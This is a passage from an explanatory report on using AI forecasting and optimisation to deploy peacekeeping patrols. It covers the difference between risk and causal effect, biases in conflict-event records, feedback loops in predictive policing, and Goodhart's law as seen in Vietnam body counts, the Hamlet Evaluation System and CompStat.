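AI could also propose experiments. If the mission assigned its next 100 deployments by lottery, the results would differ between the two worlds. In the world where peacekeepers protect, the attack rate would be about 21 per cent with them and 30 per cent without. In the world where they provoke, it would be 29.4 per cent with them and 18 per cent without. The two predicted differences are 20.4 points apart, while chance would typically move a single month's result by about 6 points, so one month would usually be enough to tell which world the mission was in. Measuring the size of the effect would take longer. An AI system could look for pairs of districts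 between which the commander has no strong preference, where a lottery would sacrifice the least. It could also look for past deployments that were decided almost at random, for example by a rota or a washed-out bridge. People would still have to approve the experiment and carry it out.

### Risk and effect

A patrol may do less good in the more dangerous place, as in North. Suppose district A has a 60 per cent chance of an attack next month, which a patrol would lower to 55 per cent, and district B has a 30 per cent chance, which a patrol would lower to 15 per cent. If the patrol goes to the district with the higher risk, it lowers the chance of an attack in A by 5 percentage points, when it could have lowered the chance in B by 15.

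*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two ways of choosing on real data, from a field experiment with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The aim was to get students to renew their financial aid applications by a June deadline. In 2017, a lottery assigned half of 25,167 students to receive extra texts and emails, which raised the share who filed on time from 37 to 43 per cent.

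The researchers then asked what would have happened if the university could remind only half the students. One rule would send reminders to the students whom a model rated least likely to file without one, who seemed to need help most. Another would send them to the students for whom reminders had the largest estimated effect. Because students had been assigned reminders by lottery, the researchers could estimate the result of either rule from those whose treatment happened to match what the rule called for. They built each rule with data from some students and scored it on others, so that fitting chance patterns could not inflate its score.

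| Which half gets reminders | Students filing on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets one | 36.5% | None |
| Those least likely to file | About 38.5% | Less than a third |
| A random half | About 40% | Half |
| Those with the largest estimated effect | 41.2% | About 68% |

Choosing students by their risk of not filing did worse than choosing them at random. Athey and colleagues think the likely reason is that students unlikely to file were also unlikely to act on a text message, while those close to filing needed only a nudge.

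Predictions were still useful as an input. The best rule, which captured about 75 per cent of the gain, started from each student's predicted chance of filing and assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a reminder would raise a 50 per cent chance of filing to 60 per cent, but a 5 per cent chance only to about 7. Researchers needed the experiment to show that this simple model fitted. It did better than a more flexible model that estimated the effect for each type of student directly, because those estimates were noisy.

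Student aid is very different from armed conflict, and a patrol may well do the most good where danger is greatest. Researchers have also run randomised tests of risk-based targeting against violence. But as in New York, the relation between risk and effect has to come from evidence about the intervention, because even accurate predictions of who would file could not have revealed it.

### How good conflict forecasts are

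Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, which gives forecasters an advantage over anyone who estimates effects. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) compares forecasts from 2011 with the conflicts of the following years.

The leading public system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) develops it with Uppsala University. PRIO (2025) reports that the forecasts correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. For 2026, VIEWS forecasts 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan from conflicts involving a government. These headline figures exclude one-sided violence, which peacekeepers are often there to prevent. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, lists such violence in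 Sudan, above all the massacre in El Fasher, among the main reasons 2025 was so deadly.

A commander needs local forecasts, which are harder to make. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested a new model against VIEWS and others on deaths from August 2024 to July 2025. It scored the models by R², which is 1 when forecasts match events perfectly and near 0 when they explain almost none of the variation. For whole countries, the new model scored 0.955 one month ahead and 0.897 twelve months ahead. For grid cells about 50 km across, it averaged 0.576, against 0.169 for VIEWS. Its advantage is less clear on a measure of the typical size of errors, where VIEWS was slightly better at two of the twelve lead times.

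Opinions differ on how far ahead such models can predict reliably. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which also tests a new model against VIEWS, uses a six-month horizon and argues that twelve months is probably too far ahead for reliable prediction. However, it covers grid cells, while the twelve-month score of 0.897 is for countries, where a long war such as Ukraine's makes one year resemble the last.

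When events are rare, accuracy is hard to judge from a single score. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists older VIEWS results for 2015 to 2017, in which the combined model had an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen violent case had a 95 per cent chance of receiving a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful one. But its average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged cases turned out to be violent, was 0.28. For example, if 100 of 10,000 cases are violent, a model that flags 90 of them and 5 per cent of the peaceful ones will raise 585 alarms, of which 495 are false.

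Forecasts get much of their accuracy from the tendency of violence to continue and to spread nearby. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a model that uses only the pattern of past conflict, with no political or economic data, and achieves higher average precision than VIEWS for all three types of violence it covers. Iacus and colleagues also found that short-range forecasts relied mostly on recent and neighbouring violence. Turning points are harder to forecast. After an earlier forecasting competition, PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* noted that even sophisticated models still missed sudden escalation and de-escalation.

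None of these scores measures whether a model can estimate the effect of a patrol. The predictors that Iacus and colleagues describe include drought, infant mortality and past deaths, but not the location of peacekeepers. Adding that location would not be enough to estimate the peacekeepers' effect. Their model can be used to calculate an elasticity, which is how much the forecast changes when one input changes. In the 200 invented districts, a forecasting model without data on risk would correctly predict more attacks where there are peacekeepers, so the elasticity for peacekeepers would be positive even though they were preventing attacks.

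### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a warning of violence may lead someone to prevent what it predicts. Suppose 100 districts like B each have a 30 per cent chance of an attack. If the mission ignores the forecast, about 30 districts will be attacked, and the forecast will look well calibrated. If the mission sends a patrol to every district, about 15 will be attacked. The forecast will then seem to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, and 85 warnings will look like false alarms instead of 70. The extra 15 are districts where a patrol prevented an attack, but no one can tell which ones they are.

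The damage spreads when the developers retrain the model. Where patrols were present in a share e of past months, a model with no record of them learns a blend of two risks:

e × (risk with a patrol) + (1 − e) × (risk without one).

If every district like B had a patrol last year, the retrained model will forecast a 15 per cent risk for those districts. A mission that patrols only where the forecast exceeds 20 per cent will then withdraw from them, even though patrols work best there, and the risk will go back up to 30 per cent. The mission will keep patrolling districts like A, where patrols achieve little, because their forecast will still be 55 per cent.

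Recording each forecast and what people did about it would help, but this is difficult for VIEWS. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, states that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, but that the team rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. The team therefore cannot tell which forecasts prompted action. The resulting distortion is probably small so far, because governments weigh a forecast alongside many other considerations. A deployment optimiser would act on its own forecasts every week, so the distortion could grow quickly.

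PRIO reports that the VIEWS team is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a protocol that would feed conflict forecasts automatically into decisions about early funding for food crises. The funding scheme had not yet started when the team reported. With a fixed trigger, an evaluator would at least know exactly which forecasts had led to action. The mission in the example could go further and train separate models for districts with and without patrols, but the confounding problem would then return.

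### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need no causal estimate at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision requires only a forecast of rain. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. They express the difference in a formula, in which X₀ is the decision, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff:

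dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on what Y turns out to be, just as an umbrella is worth more when it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value the action creates by changing Y, and for that we need a causal estimate of the action's effect. If the action cannot change Y, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the second term disappears.

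Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so a patient who will die within the year gains little from it. Using American insurance records, they estimated that if the operations planned for the 10 per cent of patients at highest risk of death went to other eligible people, there would be 10,512 fewer futile operations a year. They left out deaths in the first month, some of which the surgery may have caused, and so kept the surgery's causal effect on mortality out of the prediction.

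Some peacekeeping decisions require only a forecast of violence. A mission deciding where to store surgical kits needs to know where people are likely to be wounded, and the kits will hardly affect the fighting. The same is true of moving staff out of a town before an offensive. But if a mission is deciding where to send a patrol to deter attackers, it also needs to know whether the patrol would reduce attacks there.

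The same paper also lists finding the highest-risk young people for targeted interventions as a prediction problem. That is harder to accept, because such an intervention is meant to change what those young people do. Predicting risk would be enough if the programme were known to help the young people at highest risk most, but that is a claim about the programme's effects, and the equivalent claim was false in the New York experiment.

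Risk and effect do match when an action removes the risk completely. A judge who jails a defendant before trial prevents any crime the person would have committed outside, so the predicted risk of crime on release is also the amount of crime that detention would prevent. Even then, the forecast has to describe what would happen without the action. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers can observe behaviour on release only for defendants whom judges released. Similarly, a mission that has always patrolled an area has no record of what happens there without a patrol.

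## Studies of how violence gets recorded

Real incident records omit many attacks, and the share they omit varies by place. This reporting bias is most serious when patrols change that share.

### From an attack to a row in a database

Some attacks are missing from conflict data because no witness told anyone outside the area, an error that *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022) calls omission. For example, if armed men kill two people in a village at night, witnesses who have fled, have no phone signal or expect the men to come back may tell nobody.

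A reporter, an aid worker or a patrol then has to pass the story on. Öberg (2025) explains in *Measurement Sophistry* that local outlets cover smaller events in more detail than national or international ones, but are also more likely to favour one side. Two deaths in South might reach a provincial radio station and never reach Reuters. Reporting can also inflate the count, since two outlets may give different dates for one attack, so that it enters the database twice. Miller and colleagues found such errors throughout the automated systems of the time, some of which logged an old attack again when newspapers marked its anniversary. A current language model can avoid many of these mistakes.

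A coder then turns the text into numbers. Coders at UCDP, which publishes the GED dataset, enter "many" deaths as 3 and "dozens" as 24. According to its guide to its Sudan records, ACLED may divide a death toll reported for a whole area or period among the relevant events. Both rules are reasonable, but a district's weekly death count may partly reflect these conventions. The coder must also decide who the attackers were, because GED will include the two killings only if an organised group carried them out.

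Records can also get the location of violence wrong. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Nils Weidmann described comparing news-based data on 1,077 deadly clashes in Afghanistan with GPS-based American and coalition military records of the same clashes. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the true one, and the errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. An evaluator who used the news-based data to count attacks within 15 km of a base would therefore wrongly include or exclude many of them. The death tolls were more accurate, as the two sources agreed in about half the cases and the news did not systematically exaggerate or understate the rest.

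Some records also arrive late, a problem that *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examines. If patrols file reports the same day but news from villages without patrols takes a month, the data used to retrain an optimiser every Monday will always undercount recent violence in those villages.

### Checking the news against fuller records

To measure what the news leaves out, researchers need a more complete source to compare it with. Weidmann (2015, *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*) used a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and coded which of them had appeared in the international news. According to a later review of the study, the news covered only 28.5 per cent of the deadly insurgent attacks in 2008.

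Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to make the news, which complicated research on whether mobile phones cause violence. Phone coverage seemed to increase insurgent violence when attacks were counted from news reports. The effect disappeared when they were counted from the military's records, apparently because phones had changed how much violence outsiders heard about.

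Weidmann also proposed a test for places that have no military dataset. An attack that kills 20 people will probably be reported whether or not there is a phone mast nearby, so an effect that comes only from reporting should shrink as attacks get larger. The effect did shrink when Weidmann applied the test to Hollenbach and Pierskalla's study of phones and violence in Africa. The two researchers reran the test with several ways of ordering the attacks by size and described the results as "not suggestive of reporting bias". The Afghan finding comes from a direct comparison of two sources, so it does not depend on this dispute.

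An evaluator could run the same test on patrols, but the result would be harder to interpret. Patrols may work better against a few bandits than against a rebel column, so their effect could vary with the size of the attack even if the records were perfect.

In *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data*, von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2019) surveyed domestic election monitors across the constituencies of Malawi and Zambia and compared their answers with event datasets, including ACLED. The table gives the share of constituencies with violence in each source.

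| | Monitors | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi, before the election | 21.9% | 3.6% |
| Malawi, after the election | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Zambia, before the election | 51.3% | 16.7% |
| Zambia, after the election | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Some of the gap may come from monitors counting milder incidents than ACLED does. The pattern of the gap is more troubling than its size, because the datasets missed the most violence in sparsely populated areas and outside the places where people expected trouble. In ACLED's data, violence was more common in more urban constituencies, while the monitors' answers showed no clear relationship between violence and urbanisation.

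The sources match in the last row because each put violence in 14 of Zambia's 156 constituencies, but the study's figures imply that only six of those were the same. A map for deploying police would therefore have been mostly wrong, even though the national total would have been right. The monitors evidently missed some violence too.

Croicu and Eck (2022), in *Reporting of Non-Fatal Conflict Events*, similarly found that news reports of mass abductions in Nepal's civil war largely matched a full count over broad areas and periods, but matched it poorly at finer scales. A deployment optimiser works at the finer scale, with particular districts in particular weeks.

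Shaver's *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. It found that under-reporting varied with the intensity of the violence, the weapon, the target and the perpetrator. If a patrol led attackers to switch from bombs to knives, recorded violence could fall even if the number of victims stayed the same.

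### What UCDP's coders believe about their own numbers

An attack can enter the database with the wrong death toll. In *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), Vesco, Randahl and colleagues asked 13 UCDP coders how far they trusted the tolls they had recorded. For each of several recorded tolls, the coders rated how likely the true toll was to fall in various ranges. For an event with 13 recorded deaths, one coder put a 64 per cent chance on exactly 13 and 19 per cent on 14 to 24. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the uncertainty for any recorded number. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published a later version in 2026.

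The coders thought UCDP's figures were usually too low, especially for small events. The fitted average is slightly more than two deaths where UCDP records one, and about 130 where it records 100. The coders leaned towards thinking a figure was too high only when it was above roughly 23,000 deaths. For Syria in 2020–2022, which had many small events, the method gives a total almost 60 per cent above UCDP's. For Ethiopia, where a single event accounts for about 75,000 deaths, the estimated total is close to the recorded one but far less certain.

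These are the beliefs of 13 well-informed people and cover only events known to UCDP. Vesco and colleagues say clearly that the method cannot count deaths in attacks that nobody reported. To keep the model simple, they also left out how good the sources are in each place, which limits its use for choosing between districts. Two events with one recorded death each get the same correction, even if one happened beside a newspaper office and the other a week's walk from a road. The correction is useful for national totals, but it cannot remove a difference in recording between North and South.

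### Governments and armed groups as sources

Coders get much of their information from people with a stake in the war. Sweet (2026) argues in *Knowing What We Don't* that people involved in organised violence have more incentives to alter information than to report it accurately. Vesco and colleagues review several studies of such incentives. In one, Radford and colleagues examined almost 5,000 reports on the war in Ukraine and estimated that Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30 per cent and that both sides exaggerated the enemy's losses. Another found that during the Libyan revolution, news media in non-democracies tended to ignore government atrocities and over-report those of rebels.

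Governments can also suppress records without publishing a false number. If officials keep journalists and patrols out of a district where soldiers are attacking civilians, recorded violence there may fall while real violence rises. An optimiser would then treat the district as one of the calmest. More data from the same official sources would make this error worse. A list kept by a church or a hospital might help, if the government doesn't control it too.

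In Syria, human rights groups kept more complete records of violence in areas held by one side, where they were more active. When territory changes hands, the number of recorded killings can change even if the actual number stays the same. Peacekeepers may create the same problem when they open or close a base.

### Whether datasets can be ranked

ACLED's founder, Clionadh Raleigh, and two colleagues compared four datasets in 2023 and concluded that those with broad, adaptable definitions, such as their own, gave a more accurate picture. Öberg, who directs UCDP, replied that accuracy can only be judged against something close to a true count, and that Raleigh's team had used ACLED itself as the standard. Öberg also objected that the datasets set out to measure different things, so a dataset of wars is not faulty for omitting riots.

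Raleigh's team wrote that ACLED had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021 and UCDP only 28. Öberg answered that the 28 included only victims of one-sided violence. UCDP had recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year, more than twice ACLED's total, but in the great majority of cases its coders could not tell whether the dead were civilians or gang members. In a later article, *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, Öberg and Yilmaz traced most of the differences in the disputed cases to secondary coding rules, misrepresentations of UCDP's data and the standards for judging sources.

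Öberg has the stronger argument about method, though a UCDP director is not a neutral judge. The argument also limits what UCDP can claim, because its higher total for Mexico doesn't prove that its data are accurate. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A year before the dispute, Miller, Raleigh and other colleagues wrote that "there is no single ideal approach" to choosing definitions and sources.

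A true count in one place allows a limited ranking. Croicu and Eck compared the UN and African Union mission's direct observations of troop movements in Darfur with a news-based dataset, which Öberg identifies as ACLED, and found that none of the movements appeared in it. This is strong evidence about troop movements in Darfur, but not much evidence about massacres in Congo.

A less complete dataset may be better for a deployment optimiser if it misses the same share of attacks everywhere. A dataset that misses 60 per cent of attacks in every area would still show the percentage change that a patrol causes. One that misses 20 per cent where there are patrols and 50 per cent elsewhere is more complete but would make patrols look less effective than they are.

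### Whether peacekeepers raise the recorded share

Peacekeepers probably make records of violence more complete, because they talk to villagers, file reports, and make the roads they patrol safer for reporters. The effect should be strongest in SAGE, which contains only what a mission's staff hear about. It could also affect the public datasets, because UCDP uses reports from international organisations as well as news.

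No published study appears to have measured how the recorded share of attacks changes when peacekeepers arrive in a district or leave it. The Darfur comparison shows that a mission can record events that the news misses. That mission's analysts compiled a dataset for 2008–09 from its own reports and those of UN agencies, aid organisations and others (de Waal 2014). Critics accused the mission of underestimating the violence, but de Waal checked its figures in detail and concluded that they had been right. Neither the Darfur comparison nor de Waal's check contrasts districts with and without peacekeepers.

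*Seeing what Citizens Miss* (2026) reports the closest experiment, a field study during Côte d'Ivoire's 2020 presidential election. Citizens could report violence themselves, and some places also had a trained monitor. A monitor's presence raised the likelihood that someone reported violence by 10.7 percentage points and did not change how citizens behaved. However, a monitor's job is to report, while a patrol has other work to do and may stay only an hour.

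Peacekeepers could also reduce how much of the violence gets recorded. Villagers may stop talking if they think soldiers pass names to the government, and attackers who fear witnesses may turn to kinds of violence that are harder to notice. A mission should measure how recording changes in its own area before assuming that it rises or falls.

### How better records can make a good patrol look bad

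Suppose a district would suffer 100 attacks in three months without a patrol and 70 with one. Without the patrol, 40 per cent of attacks enter the records. With it, the share rises to 70 per cent because soldiers hear about more of them.

| | Attacks | Share recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patrol | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| With the patrol | 70 | 70% | 49 |

The patrol prevents 30 attacks every three months, but the number recorded rises by nine, from 40 to 49. An optimiser that minimises recorded attacks would withdraw the patrol. The number recorded would then fall back to 40, and the withdrawal would appear to have worked, even though 30 more attacks were taking place every three months.

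Randomisation does not solve this. If a lottery decided which of many such districts received a patrol, confounding would disappear, and the mission would obtain a very precise estimate that patrols add nine recorded attacks. To find the effect on real attacks it needs to know the recorded share as well. Let R be the number of recorded attacks, ρ (the Greek letter rho) the share recorded and Y the number of real attacks, so that R = ρY. Then

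Y(1) / Y(0) = [R(1) / R(0)] ÷ [ρ(1) / ρ(0)].

Here that is 1.225 ÷ 1.75 = 0.7, the true fall of 30 per cent. The formula also gives a break-even point. If the share without a patrol is 40 per cent, the patrol reduced violence as long as the share with it is above 49 per cent. A commander may be confident that the share with a patrol is above 49 per cent without knowing the exact figure.

The example assumes a large change in recording. If the share of attacks recorded rose by only 10.7 points, by rough analogy with the Ivorian monitors, the 70 attacks would produce about 35 records. The optimiser would keep the patrol but would estimate the fall at about 11 per cent instead of 30. A patrol elsewhere with a smaller real benefit could easily look better.

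### How patrols and records reinforce each other

A system makes the opposite mistake when it treats recorded attacks as a measure of need and sends patrols wherever they are highest. Two districts might each suffer 100 attacks without a patrol. In one, a patrol cuts attacks to 70, of which 49 are recorded. The other has no patrol, and 40 of its 100 attacks are recorded. The system therefore keeps the patrol where it is and sends the next one there too. If the second patrol cuts attacks to 60 but raises the recorded share from 70 to 90 per cent, recorded attacks rise to 54 and the district seems to need a third patrol, although the other district still has 100 attacks and no patrol.

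*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this feedback loop in predictive policing, which uses software to suggest where officers should patrol based on past crime records. The study applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Those records clustered in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding 20 per cent more crime wherever they went, the algorithm's predictions became still more concentrated in the places it had already selected.

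*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the feedback using an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for North and 40 for South, and officers have a 50 per cent chance of finding a crime on each visit to either. Over 100 days, if the proportions in the urn barely change, they find about 30 crimes in 60 visits to North and 20 in 40 visits to South. The new records repeat the 60–40 split, even though crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods. If North has even slightly more crime, nearly every patrol in the model eventually goes there.

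Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. When officers find a crime, the system adds a ball with a probability equal to the share of patrols going to the *other* neighbourhood. North's 30 crimes then add 30 × 0.4 = 12 balls, and South's 20 add 20 × 0.6 = 12, so the urn moves towards the true ratio of crime. The correction works only if every place keeps getting some visits and the system knows how likely each visit was. It also assumes that patrols do not change the amount of crime. A peacekeeping mission wants to learn whether patrols reduce violence, so the corrected system would map violence more fairly but would not show what patrols prevent.

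Defenders of predictive policing replied that commercial systems did not work like the Oakland simulation. PredPol said that it did not use drug offences, and systems that rely on burglaries and car thefts get most of their records from victims who call the police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a Los Angeles trial that randomised whether officers followed the algorithm's map or a human analyst's. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison credible. The comparison does not show whether the algorithm and the analysts shared a bias from the same past records.

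Using victims' reports weakens the feedback loop between patrols and crime records, but the records remain uneven. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) built a simulation from surveys in Bogotá that asked people about crimes they had suffered and whether they had reported them. In the simulation, software trained on victims' reports moved its predicted hot spots away from high-crime districts where people seldom called the police. Peacekeeping data have both problems because some reports come from patrols and others from villagers, whose access to phones varies greatly.

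### Estimating the attacks that nobody recorded

One remedy uses the overlap between independent lists. Suppose a mission records 40 attacks in a district, a church network records 30, and 12 attacks appear on both lists. The mission has found 12 of the church's 30, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all attacks, its 40 records imply a total of 100:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100,

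where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of attacks on both. Guzmán and colleagues used overlapping lists to estimate that up to 30 per cent of killings of trade unionists in Colombia between 1999 and 2008 had gone unrecorded.

The calculation requires that analysts match attacks correctly across lists and that being on one list does not make an attack more likely to be on the other. A patrol can break the second condition. Suppose a patrol reduces attacks from 100 to 70, and soldiers record 49 of the 70. If they share their reports with the church network, its list might contain 24 attacks, 20 of which are also on the mission's list. The formula then gives about 59 attacks, so the patrol appears to have prevented 41 instead of 30. With three or more lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence between them, but they must still make an assumption about the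 attacks on no list. More lists of the same kind will not help if a village is so isolated that no organisation hears from it.

A second approach models violence and recording separately. The data show only the recorded share, ρ, multiplied by the number of attacks, Y, so 40 records could mean 100 attacks with 40 per cent recorded or 50 with 80 per cent. To separate the two, an analyst needs something that changes recording without changing violence. A storm that knocks out a phone mast might qualify, unless the attackers also relied on phones. If nothing qualifies, the analyst should try a range of recorded shares and see whether the recommendation changes.

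Household surveys avoid the reporting chain by asking a random sample of people what happened to them. The mission can ask the same questions in districts with and without patrols. But interviewers cannot reach families who have fled or died, and people may say less when soldiers are nearby. Rare events also require large samples. If attacks affect 2 per cent of households without patrols and 1.4 per cent with them, a survey would need roughly 7,300 households in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if attacks cluster in a few villages.

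*Crowdseeding in Eastern Congo* (2016) describes a method between a survey and an incident database. Researchers chose villages at random, so coverage did not depend on where journalists or soldiers already were. Villagers reported events by text message as they happened. A mission could keep such a network running when it moved its patrols, but it would have to check that villagers reported as freely with soldiers present as without them.

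Satellite images cover a village in the same way whether or not it has a patrol. Software can compare images from before and after an attack and count burned houses across a whole province. The images do not show who lit the fire, and clouds can hide the damage for weeks in the rainy season. They also miss beatings, abductions and most killings, so an evaluator would need to pair them with reports from residents.

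## Cases in which a security measure became the target

Even complete records of violence can mislead a mission once it rewards people, or programs software, to improve the recorded number. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this general problem in monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

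*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that optimising a proxy does not always cause harm, because the result depends on the measure, the choices available and the setting. A mission therefore needs to know how a particular proxy could fail.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Some proxies have little to do with the outcome from the start. A mission might count the leaflets it hands out about protection, but a village can receive thousands without any change in what armed men do there. Even a fairly good proxy overstates the benefit of the best-scoring option, because random error has usually raised its score. Suppose planners estimate how many attacks each of many plans would prevent, and half the variance in their estimates is random error. If the real differences and the errors both follow bell curves, a plan estimated to prevent 20 more attacks than average will, on average,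 prevent only 10 more.

Other proxies work in their usual range but become unreliable at extreme values. Where units make one to five patrols a day, districts with more patrols may well suffer fewer attacks. Software that maximises patrols might schedule 20 a day, each so short that the soldiers never leave their vehicles. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from maximising a proxy depends on how common very large errors in it are. If they are common enough, raising the proxy further stops helping and can do harm.

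People can also change the figures. A commander whose superiors want fewer attacks might log an armed raid on a market as an ordinary theft.

Finally, opponents can change their behaviour. An armed group that notices patrols go to burned villages may start abducting people instead, or burn a few houses in one valley to draw soldiers away from another.

Manheim and Garrabrant's widely used classification of these failures, summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), puts gaming under one heading and adds causal failure, in which changing the measure may not affect the goal because the link between them was never causal.

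### Body counts in Vietnam

The US government never let its military invade Laos or North Vietnam on a large scale, so commanders relied heavily on attrition. If communist forces in South Vietnam lost more people than they could replace, they would shrink and perhaps give up. Units therefore counted enemy bodies after battles. According to the historian Edwin Moïse in *The War in Numbers*, headquarters added 28 more for every 100 known dead, and later 35, to account for fighters who would die of their wounds or be permanently disabled.

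In the Vietnam War, US officers who reported few bodies were less likely to be promoted. Ordinary soldiers also had a reason to want high counts, because units with low counts got fewer comforts, as the magazine Guernica recounts. Some officers counted dead civilians as enemy troops, and others invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he admitted over the radio that he had no count, the caller told him to make one up.

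Douglas Kinnard, a former general, sent a 60-item survey to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, according to the US Army War College's War Room. Nearly two-thirds called the body count "often inflated", as History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports. *A My Lai a Month* reports that in Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. That is about one weapon for every 15 claimed deaths. Survivors may have carried off some rifles, but the gap suggests that many of the dead were unarmed civilians.

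Moïse nevertheless argues that the United States probably did not exaggerate total enemy losses. Many fighters died from disease, or in bombing and shelling where nobody could count them, and these uncounted deaths at least roughly offset the falsely reported ones. But a total that is right because two large errors cancel out is of little use for comparing units or districts, since a division that shot civilians could still look more effective than one that did not.

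Headquarters also changed what it counted. In 1967 intelligence analysts concluded that enemy strength was well above the published figure. Senior commanders feared the press reaction and suggested leaving the militias out of the count. In October the official total fell from about 296,000 to 236,000, although the figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen. Moïse thinks that if headquarters had acknowledged how fast enemy forces were growing, it might have taken warnings of the January 1968 Tet Offensive more seriously.

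### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which began in 1967, measured how far the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. Each month American district advisers graded every hamlet on security and on development, such as schools and clinics. Grade A meant firm government control. Grade D meant that the National Liberation Front (NLF), the communist-led insurgency, had a significant presence at night, and grade E meant that it dominated at night. A final grade, VC, meant that the NLF fully controlled the hamlet.

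The Army soon commissioned a test of the system, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968). Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers compared the answers with the advisers' grades. The correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) was only 0.07 with residents and 0.35 with hamlet chiefs, rising to 0.53 with the chiefs on security alone. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for security trends but not yet for planning hamlet by hamlet, which is the level at which a deployment optimiser would use it.

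The interviewers could not safely enter hamlets graded E or VC, which made up more than a third of those graded in January 1968. The test therefore left out the places where the NLF was strongest.

Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers were inflating their grades. Only one of the 40 they interviewed admitted to being influenced by how a superior would react. They warned the Army not to let the grades become a way of rating the advisers themselves. Moïse, by contrast, writes that officers whose careers depended on progress often pushed the grades up. Both accounts may be right, since the interviews took place in the system's first year and relied partly on what the advisers said about themselves.

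Moïse also writes that the measure could leave out the communities the NLF controlled most completely. If a community had no government administration, the government might not recognise it as a hamlet, and it would not be counted. In the months after the first report, the Americans found hundreds of hamlets missing from the government's lists.

The hamlet grades were still informative, and Moïse considers them probably more realistic than the body counts. The share of graded hamlets with an A, B or C fell from 45 per cent in January 1968 to 40 per cent in May, after the Tet Offensive, and reached 81 per cent by early 1970. The later gains were partly shallow, because the priority under "fast-and-thin" pacification was at least superficial control of as many hamlets as possible. Fewer than 4 per cent had an A.

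### Crime recording under CompStat

CompStat, which the New York Police Department introduced in 1994, combines computer maps of crime with regular meetings at which commanders answer for their figures. It focuses on seven serious "index" crimes. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) cites a retired officer who said that commanders' posts and promotions depended on CompStat.

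Other retired officers described ways to lower the numbers without preventing any crime. One saw a clear robbery split into two lesser offences, a larceny and an assault. Another said that thefts were recorded as "lost property". Officers could also undervalue stolen goods, because a theft counted as a serious crime only if the goods were worth more than $1,000.

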